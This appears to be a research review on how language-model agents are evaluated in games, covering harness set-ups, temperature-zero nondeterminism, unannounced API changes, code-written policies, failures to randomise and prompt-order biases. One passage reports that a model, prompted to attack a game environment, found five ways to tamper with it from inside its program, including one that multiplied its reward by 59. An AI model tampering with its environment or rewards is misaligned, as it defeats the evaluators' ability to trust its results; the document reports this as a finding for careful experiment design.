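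In the hardest task, putting one object next to another, success rose from 8.3% to 72.5% with no change to the weights. The average over five tasks rose from 65.5% to 79.2%, and the hardest task accounted for 94% of that gain. The 72.5% is the best result from several optimisation settings, and the 120 test episodes used only 20 different layouts, so they too are not independent. Neither problem comes close to explaining a 64-point difference.

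Some of the gain probably came from new information. The calls that analysed and rewrote the prompts included a description of the environment's physics. The playing agent never saw this description directly, but the rewritten prompts could include information from it. In the pond game, the equivalent would be an optimiser that adds "restraint works better if the other agent can punish you" to the system prompt. The agent might then play better, but the improvement would come from the prompt.

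The set-up around a leading model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a single-agent test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The results for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down by reasoning effort, show how the settings interact:

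| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Reasoning effort appears to matter enormously in the standard set-up but hardly in the adapted one, so a researcher who tested only one would reach a different conclusion depending on which they chose.

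OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the official harness, the model received its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells the service that provides these settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

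These are puzzle scores, so they don't show whether cooperation would rise or fall in a social dilemma. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning might be better at sticking to a threat, but it might also be better at remembering a plan to defect in the last round. A study of several models can give them all the same minimal harness or give each the one its developer designed. ARC Prize now reports results for both, which seems right for games too when the budget allows.

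### Randomness at temperature zero

One call per history may not be enough even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, because identical prompts can still get different replies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts exactly at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

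This happens because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concludes that the main reason is that batch size varies with server load. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may change too.

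Replies to the same prompt can differ in wording and still choose the same action, but sometimes the substance changes too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that they vary negligibly between runs when they are near 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeated calls are therefore most likely to produce different actions when the decision between two catches is close. If the model reasons before it answers, the close decision may come much earlier, in the choice of a word that steers the reasoning toward one catch or the other.

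A fixed random seed doesn't fully solve the problem on an ordinary server, as Fernandes and colleagues note about their own experiments. Researchers who run an open model themselves can use software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. Everyone else should repeat the calls even at temperature zero and spread them over different hours, because 40 calls sent in one burst may all run under similar server conditions.

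### Unannounced changes to the model

A provider can also change what it serves under a model's name. It might fine-tune the weights, store them at lower precision to save money, or edit a hidden system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to detect these and other changes from outside.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, asking for the probabilities of a single token each time. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services (15%). Surprisingly, 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, even though their weights are published. Two providers declined to give details when asked about earlier suspected changes, and one said it makes changes regularly. The researchers detected the 37 changes statistically and did not confirm their causes, so some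 may be harmless changes in software or hardware.

Researchers who run one model in March and another in June could easily mistake such a change for a difference between harnesses or co-players. Alternating the conditions is safer because any change then affects them all. Repeating one frozen history at the start and end of the study also helps, but it detects only large shifts. With 40 calls each time, it would usually detect a shift from 50% to 80% and usually miss one from 50% to 60%. Comparing token probabilities, where the provider makes them available, detects smaller shifts.

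### Having the model write its policy as a program

All these difficulties come from calling the model again at every step. A researcher can instead ask it once for a program that chooses the actions. In the pond game, the threat to take big catches forever needs only a few lines:

```
def choose_catch(pond, past_catches):
    if "big" in past_catches:
        return "big"
    return "small"
```

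Here `past_catches` lists everything both agents have caught so far. The program gives an exact answer for every possible history, including those that no episode reaches, and its answers don't change over time. Estimating a policy with 40 calls at each of the ten-round game's 349,525 histories would take about 14 million calls, while a computer can run a short program on all of them almost immediately. It can also compute a best response to the program, and from that the program's exploitability.

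Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, used this approach in two grid games with ten agents. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can knock rivals out of play for a while. In Cleanup, described earlier, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and here cleaning loses the agent a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python function that takes the full state of the game and an agent's number and returns an action. The harness checked the code, ran it for 50 steps to catch errors, and then had all ten agents use it in complete games. Three times, the model received the code and the results and wrote an improved version.

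In one version of the experiment, the feedback contained only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability (how late in the game agents were still collecting rewards) and peace (how many agents remained in play). The table shows the total reward of all ten agents per step.

| Program | Claude, Gathering | Gemini, Gathering | Claude, Cleanup | Gemini, Cleanup |
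|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1.85 | 3.71 | −1.01 | 0.45 |
| Revised with reward only | 3.47 | 4.58 | 1.14 | 1.79 |
| Revised with reward and social measures | 3.53 | 4.59 | 1.37 | 2.75 |

Revision helped in every case, but the social measures made a clear difference only in Cleanup. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward there can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and the reward alone doesn't indicate which. Sustainability falls when there are too few, because the apples run out, and equality falls when there are too many, because cleaning lowers the cleaners' own reward. Consistent with this, the programs written with the social measures adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution level, while those written without them used fixed roles. The explanation is a good one, but each figure rests on three independent runs, and for Gemini in Cleanup the results with and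 without the social measures overlap considerably.

Gallego acknowledges that the games are small and that all the agents share one program. The shared program matters most when interpreting the results as strategic behaviour. No agent can switch to a greedier policy while the rest stay the same, so maximising the average reward is the same as maximising the team's total. That removes the conflict that makes Cleanup a social dilemma. The results show how well a model can organise ten cooperating agents, but they don't test whether it would free-ride if it controlled only one. The programs also receive the whole map as input, which players in the original games do not.

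Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, kept the conflict between players. In their games, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. Two copies of Kimi-K2, an open model, wrote programs to play ten rounds of either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or a grid game about collecting coins. They then saw each other's code and the results and rewrote their programs, ten times in all. The prompts told some players to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

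The players adapted to each other. A GPT-4o judge classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. These labels depend on the judge, which also saw each player's own written description of its strategy. The code became simpler over time in the prisoner's dilemma, as the players settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but mostly became more complex in the coin game. Players told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. A model may well have known tit-for-tat from its training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this prior knowledge among their limitations, along with the restriction to two players and the assumption that players can read each other's code.

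Rewriting also brings back part of the original difficulty. Each program is a fixed policy for ten rounds, but the next program is sampled from the model's replies to a prompt containing the past. Even without rewriting, a model may write different programs when given the same request twice. Claude's first drafts for Cleanup scored from −7.90 to 0.93. Reading a program reveals its exact policy, but finding out what a model tends to write takes many samples.

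Reading code isn't foolproof either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 published programs for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but running the program shows directly whether it cooperates, though it needs repeated runs if it makes random choices.

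The harness needs to isolate the code it runs. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the environment, the model found five ways to tamper with the game from inside its program, one of which multiplied the reward by 59. Gallego saw no such behaviour in the ordinary experiments.

A program written by a model may also play differently from the same model prompted turn by turn. When writing code, the model may choose a textbook strategy that it wouldn't follow in the middle of a game, for example after a broken promise. One can check this directly by running the program on each frozen history, sending the model the corresponding prompt 40 times, and comparing the actions.

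## Whether models can play mixed strategies

A program that should take a big catch three times in ten can draw a random number and act on it. A model prompted for its next move has no such step, so its choices vary only as much as token sampling makes them. This matters little in the pond game, which has equilibria without random play, but some other games have no such equilibria.

Suppose a warden can watch one bank of a pond each night, and a poacher picks one bank to fish from. If the warden always watches the east bank, or alternates between banks, a poacher who learns the pattern will never be caught. The only safe plan is to choose a bank at random each night, with probabilities that make neither bank better for the poacher. The warden has to work out those probabilities and then choose according to them, and could fail at either step.

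### A game that separates the two tasks

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the two abilities separately. The first test was asymmetric matching pennies, a game like the warden's in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base prize. The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
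|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Suppose Row plays Top with probability q. Column then expects q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from Left and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from Right. If one of these payoffs were larger, Column would always choose that action, and Row could take advantage. The two payoffs are equal when q = 1/2. Suppose Column plays Left with probability p. Row then expects kp + (1 − p) from Top and p + 2(1 − p) from Bottom, and these are equal when p = 1/k.

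Row's own prize therefore has no effect on how often Row should play Top. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 8 leaves Row at 50% and cuts Column's share of Left from 50% to 12.5%. Similarly, a bonus for arrests on the east bank would leave the warden's equilibrium schedule unchanged and make the poacher go west more often. Most people don't play the equilibrium. When the economists Goeree and Holt ran the game with human players in 2001, 96% of those playing Row chose Top at multiplier 8. Column can respond by always playing Right, which earns close to 2 instead of the equilibrium's 1.5.

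Foster gave the game to three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), none of which is its maker's strongest. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed both players' prizes in dollars. It included no instruction to randomise or maximise earnings.

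Each prompt came in 12 versions. They used three pairs of letters as names for the actions, assigned each pair both ways round and listed the actions in both orders. Foster collected 40 replies per version from the open-weight models and 10 from the commercial ones, each in a fresh conversation, and repeated this with base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The base prize made little difference. The table shows the results with reasoning on.

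| Player | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

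All six models, when playing as Row, chose the action that could win them the large prize about as often as Goeree and Holt's human players did. The models differed more as Column, ranging from never playing Left to playing it nearly half the time.

### Even shares without random play

At multiplier 2, where both roles should split evenly, every model's share was within about two points of 50%. This even split came from the order in which the prompts listed the actions. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Half the prompts listed Top first, so these choices averaged close to the equilibrium split.

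Foster would have recorded Top nearly always or nearly never with only one version of the prompt, and the average over the 12 versions alone would have made the models seem to mix perfectly. Nemotron's 47% for Left at the higher multipliers also results from averaging across versions, since it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies as Column. A share near one half is evidence of random play only if it also appears within each version of the prompt.

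When Haiku and Gemma played Column, their replies to the same prompt varied, and at multiplier 8 they chose Left about as often as in equilibrium. Because a policy is defined as a set of action probabilities, this counts as a mixed strategy, regardless of what produced it. The match with equilibrium was probably a coincidence, though, because the equilibrium share of Left halves between multipliers 4 and 8, while the models' share fell by less than three percentage points.

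### Computing the mix and then picking one action

Foster read 68 replies from the games at multipliers 4 and 8 to see how models reached their choices. Of the 48 from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku, 45 gave the correct equilibrium probabilities, but all 45 then argued for a single action. Replies that chose Right often pointed out that the equilibrium gives Right more weight, as if a 75% probability were a reason to choose it every time. Most of those that chose Left broke the tie by comparing the players' joint earnings. One of Gemma's replies noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

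This reasoning has some merit. If the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, both actions have the same expected payoff, so neither is a mistake, and the prompt said that the players would never meet again. But an opponent can send the same prompt to the same model a hundred times before the game begins and learn which action it usually picks, whereas a human stranger who always picks Top in a one-off game is much harder to study in advance.

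Gemini's mistakes came earlier, when it predicted the other player's choices. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it chose Right. These predictions can't both be right for the same game, because Row should play Bottom against a Column who always plays Right. Recognising the experiment didn't fix this either. At multiplier 4 and a base prize of $100, the name Goeree or Holt appeared in the summaries of Gemini's reasoning for 42% of its replies as Row.

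### Following probabilities given in the prompt

Foster's second task removed the opponent and the prizes. Each prompt instructed the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise, and the task covered nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal and reasoning was on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840.

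The models' average error across the nine targets was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. They did no better than a player who always chose the more likely letter, and chose evenly between the two when the target was 50%, who would have an average error of 15.4 points. Reasoning roughly doubled Qwen's error, from 9.1 points to 18.4.

Many of the models' replies described an imaginary draw, such as a die landing on a number. Keywords for such a draw appeared in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma's. If the imagined draws had been fair, the less likely letter would have come up in about 17% of the replies with unequal targets, but Gemma never chose it. When a model writes "the coin lands on heads", it generates the outcome the same way it generates any other word.

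Earlier models behaved much the same. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. The share of "1" was close to a step function, near zero for targets below 50% and near 100% above. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls when the target was 45%. When asked to choose evenly between "sun" and "moon", the same model answered "sun" 98% of the time, but lowering the target for "sun" to 49% reduced its share to zero. The instruction strongly affected the model's answers, but the model responded as if asked which answer was likelier.

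This happened even when a model had worked out the probability for itself. In one task, a stretch of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and the model had to assign it to one of them so that the final counts would reflect the genes' true activity. All five models tested concluded that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never answered "A". In a version of matching pennies where the matching player should choose heads 40% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again produced a step. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 gave more complicated responses that were also wrong.

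### Past choices bring patterns

In a repeated game, the model can usually see its earlier moves and could use them to balance its choices. Foster tested this with sequences of ten decisions at the same stated probabilities. With a target of 50%, seeing the record of past choices brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%. But they did this by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, while random play would switch in half of them. An opponent who has seen the last choice can therefore predict the next one most of the time, even though the overall share is close to the target.

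When the target was one third, Gemma and Qwen balanced their choices within most sequences to match it. Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in only about 12 sequences, because the count would vary more. The other four models still chose the more likely letter almost every time.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections when they asked for several answers in one reply. The first answer was the usual step, and the second often compensated for it. With ten answers per reply, the average came much closer to the target, but the number of "1"s varied far too little from reply to reply.

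In actual play, models' moves can also depend on earlier rounds. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against each other, with payoffs that make the equilibrium one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended significantly on whether the player had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 human players. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only about six such runs among the models. In half of the runs, then, an opponent could use the last result to help predict the next move, a pattern that the overall shares of the three moves don't show.

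### What training does to randomness

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models of two sizes with four tuned versions of each. The models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their probabilities for the next move and always countered the most likely one. They also played hide and seek with seven hiding places against a similar program.

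The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the larger models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Best of the tuned versions | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta's own tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

All four tuned versions did worse than the base model in both games and at both sizes. This makes sense because tuning rewards a model for settling on one good answer, which these games punish. But both games call for equal probabilities, which suits a base model with no strong preference, so the results don't show that a base model could find and follow a mix of one eighth and seven eighths. The models also answered without reasoning first, and Meta has since released much newer ones.

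### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Raising the temperature is not a reliable remedy, because it pushes the probabilities towards equality, whatever the right probabilities are. Suppose a model playing Column gives Right a probability of 98% at temperature 1. The odds are 49 to 1, and doubling the temperature takes their square root, giving 7 to 1, or 87.5%, which is the equilibrium at multiplier 8. To reach the equilibrium at multiplier 4, the same model would need a temperature of about 3.5. Choosing the right temperature therefore requires knowing both the equilibrium and the model's starting probability. If the model favours the wrong action, no temperature is high enough, because raising it can bring that action's probability down towards 50% but never below.

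Foster varied the temperature for the open-weight models with reasoning off. As Gemma's temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.5, its share of Left at multiplier 8 increased from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%. On the second task, Qwen at temperature 1.25 chose the less likely letter slightly more often overall than it should have. Its average error was still 9.5 points, so it had enough total randomness but distributed it wrongly across the targets.

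Reasoning further weakens the effect of temperature. A higher temperature changes the wording of the reasoning, but if nearly every version ends with the more likely answer, the action stays the same. When Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2, the step remained.

High temperatures also make more replies invalid. At a temperature of 1.5, only 85% of Qwen's answers in Foster's game were valid. West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their next-token distributions were at least as spread out as the base model's, then asked for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the probability spread by the higher temperature went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

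### Making a random choice from a random string

A model can use the randomness in the token draw by doing a little arithmetic. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instructed models to write a random string first and then compute their choice from it. Suppose an agent wants to take a big catch with probability 0.3 and writes "kT7$q". The standard character codes are 107, 84, 55, 36 and 113, which add up to 395. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. The agent takes a big catch only if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2, so it takes a small one.

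The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because adding the codes reduces the effect of bias in each character. Suppose each code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of n codes is odd then differs from one half by 0.4ⁿ / 2. This difference is 20 percentage points for one character and about half a point for five.

With a target of 30% heads and 70% tails, a model that always answers tails is off by 30 points. In batches of 100 replies, GPT-4o was off by 30 points with an ordinary prompt and by 10.8 with the string method. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 26.2 points to 4.3, about as good as the 4.0 from a conventional random-number generator. All five models improved on this task with the method, and o4-mini had the largest remaining error, at 13.1 points.

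The method fails if a model takes a shortcut. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with a 7, and in 50 of its replies it chose heads or tails from the first character alone. Longer strings help only up to a certain length. In a harder task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1 did best with strings of about 24 characters, probably because longer ones led to more arithmetic errors.

Misaki and Akiba also tried the method in rock-paper-scissors, playing 100 games against each of ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The model's average score was close to zero, the expected result of perfectly random play, and it did worse with ordinary prompts. The prompt told the model to draw its move from the equilibrium, so the test mainly measured whether it could carry out a known mixed strategy.

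### A random-number tool and its limits

Foster instead gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether and how to use it. On the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool in nearly every decision, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Sampling noise alone would produce errors of about 1.3 points for the open-weight models and 2.5 for the commercial ones, so the tool essentially solves the problem of carrying out a given mix.

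In the game, the models also had to realise they needed the tool. To measure how predictable they remained, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, found the opponent's best fixed action against one half, and calculated what that action earned against the other half. The last two columns show the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all three multipliers.

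| Model | Used the tool at k = 4 and 8 | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The last four models were still exploitable. For Haiku and Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but these models gave fewer replies, so Luna's gain could still be as high as 9%. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at multiplier 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action, and almost never when a large prize was at stake. The paragraph offering the tool is also a hint that randomness might be useful, so some of the improvement may come from the hint.

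Nemotron drew a number nearly every time and still did worst, because it drew with the wrong probabilities. As Column at multiplier 8, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always plays Top earns 3.1 times the base prize against that, compared with 1.875 times in equilibrium. Gemini's choices were on average more than twice as far from the equilibrium shares as Nemotron's, but an opponent gained only half as much, so average error in percentage points is a poor substitute for exploitability. Gemini played Right almost always, which at multiplier 8 limits Row to at most 2 times the base prize.

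Foster's hypothetical opponent knows which version of the prompt the model received. If it didn't know the order in which the actions were listed, it couldn't exploit a model that always picks the first action at multiplier 2. But a harness normally uses the same order throughout, so an opponent could learn the habit after a few games.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested models on a game in which each player has seven horses and races them one at a time. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. In every round, each model was given a random move that it could follow or ignore. The weaker models mostly ignored these suggestions. The stronger ones followed them more when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium, but less against weak opponents. Following them less against weak opponents may be good play, since a player can earn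 more by exploiting a predictable opponent than by choosing at random.

### Stated and sampled probabilities

A harness can ask the model for a probability for each action and then draw the action in code. The model then doesn't have to randomize, although one with Nemotron's probabilities would be just as exploitable as before. This also makes the policy much easier to study, because one reply gives a whole set of probabilities, whereas estimating them from choices takes dozens of calls. The probabilities may still differ between replies, so a single reply isn't enough to establish the policy.

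A harness that draws actions from a model's stated probabilities changes the model's policy. Suppose a model at a full pond states a 30% probability for a big catch, yet takes a small one in all 40 replies when asked to choose. Its probability of taking a big catch is 30% when the harness draws the action and close to zero when the model chooses. All five models showed this kind of gap in Yang and Zhang's gene task. Researchers should therefore report stated probabilities as the model's play only if the harness drew the actions from them.

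## How names, order, wording and recognition change play

Anyone who writes a harness has to name the actions, list them in some order and put a story around them. The definition of a Markov game includes none of these choices, so varying them is a useful test. If two prompts describe the same game, a policy for that game should behave the same way under both.

A model acts alike under two equivalent prompts if it gives corresponding actions the same probability after corresponding histories. Suppose one prompt offers a big or a small catch, and another offers a red net that has the same effects as the big catch or a blue net that has the same effects as the small one. A model that takes the big catch 30% of the time should then use the red net 30% of the time. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines two games with a single move as equivalent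 if renaming the actions turns one description into the other without changing any payoff. In a Markov game, the renaming must also preserve the states, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and what each agent observes.

The consistency score runs from 0 to 1, and a model gets 1 if its action probabilities are identical under every description of the game. The score is 1 − D / log 2, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action probabilities under the two descriptions that differ most. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A model that cooperates 9% of the time under one description and 32% under another still gets 0.94, so the gap in percentage points is worth reporting too. A model that always takes small catches gets a perfect score whatever the payoffs are, so researchers should also change the game itself and check that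 the model's play changes.

### Action names and listing order

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open-weight models through several classic games, changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Qwen3-14B cooperated 85% of the time in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered that rate by 58 percentage points. The same swap lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate by 40 points, from 94%.

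Most changes of this kind had much less effect. Presenting the same information differently, for example by turning a table of past moves into prose, shifted play significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by adding a selfish persona or calling one action "exploiting", did so in 56 of 111. In the repeated games, each altered version had only ten runs per model, so smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. These results also don't show how leading models behave.

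The order in which options are listed can also produce results that look like social behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names, aiming to match the other. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the measure could detect it. For the five with complete records, all of the first 20 interactions matched on the first name in the list. The harness also substituted that name for any unreadable reply.

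Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in its own random order. The five models still settled on the same name, so they did prefer the name itself, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree on it. The shared order had hidden this back-and-forth.

### What counterbalancing fixes

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or giving each action every name and position equally often. Affonso drew the two action letters for each game at random from six pairs and shuffled the options every round. A preference for the letter J or for the first option then can't raise or lower the average cooperation rate.

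The average no longer has the bias, but each individual prompt still does, as with Foster's models that nearly always chose the first-listed action. A company that deploys an agent with one fixed prompt will get that prompt's full bias.

How often the harness shuffles the options also matters in a repeated game. Suppose two agents at a full pond always pick whichever catch comes first in the prompt. If the harness uses one random order for both agents throughout an episode, half the episodes contain only small catches and half only big ones. Each agent's average value is (20 + 12) / 2 = 16. If the harness shuffles at every step, separately for each agent, both seem to choose at random, and the average value is 13.4. Big catches make up half the total in both cases. Shuffling every round, as Affonso did, makes a fixed habit look like noise, which a co-player may then punish.

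*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* shows why readers should check whether a study varied its action labels and their order. In its main experiment, the actions were always A and B, in that order, and the lines describing the payoffs also kept the same order. A was always the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents chose A 23 points more often when they could exchange messages, but this design can't distinguish a rise in cooperation from a stronger preference for the letter A. The researchers disclose the fixed labels and order in their supplement and call the matter unresolved.

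Using letters as action names can also cause parsing errors. When a reply in that study was longer than one letter, the parser took the first standalone capital A or B, so it would have read "A fair choice is B" as A. This may have been rare, since the prompt asked for a single letter, but A is still a poor name for an action in English because it is also a common word.

### The size of the payoffs

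Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so all best responses and equilibria stay the same. If all the pond's rewards were ten times larger, taking big catches from a full pond against a patient co-player would earn 206.9 instead of 20.69, and restraint would earn 200 instead of 20.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The numbers were penalties, which the agents had to keep low:

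| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 10 | 2 |

Choosing A always gives the agent a smaller penalty, so A is defection, and the labels never changed. The researchers multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 40 games per setting, in English and in Vietnamese. A line in each prompt gave the agent a cooperative or a selfish persona.

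GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude showed no consistent pattern. Huynh and colleagues also write that the smallest penalties led to frequent defection across all the models, which seems to conflict with their result for Mistral. Position also seemed to matter. The player named "Agent 1" tended towards constant defection and "Agent 2" towards more varied and cooperative play, although the game is the same for both.

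For comparison, they also changed the incentives in a public goods game. Each of three players could pay 10 into a pot, which the harness multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. Contributing therefore cost a player 6.33, 3.33 or 0.33, after subtracting the player's own share of the multiplied contribution. Cooperation rose with the multiplier, so the models did respond to a change in the game itself.

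Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), a team overlapping with the earlier one, repeated the scaling test with newer models and far more data in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They ran 10,000 games in five languages at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, with each model playing against itself. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the rate was with a cooperative persona than with a selfish one, first for the two scales where no penalty exceeded 1, then for the eight larger scales.

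| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Some gap between the highest and lowest rates would appear by chance, because the gap can't be negative. Han and colleagues therefore reshuffled the scale labels among the games thousands of times. For each model, a gap as large as the observed one appeared in at most about one reshuffle in 400. The models' curves often ran in opposite directions, so the average over all five moved by only 15 points, while three of the models each moved by more.

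Surprisingly, when penalties were small, every model cooperated more if the prompt called it selfish. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but one possible explanation is that the models sometimes mistook penalties for rewards. If the numbers in Huynh's table were rewards, B would always earn more for the agent choosing it, but the pair would do best if both chose A, so A would be the cooperative option. A model that made this mistake while trying to cooperate would choose A, and the harness would record a defection. Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest scale.

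This explanation doesn't account for why small numbers make the reversal more common, but it is easy to test. Subtracting each penalty from 10 gives the same game with rewards of 4, 10, 0 and 8. If the personas then work as intended, the models had misread the sign.

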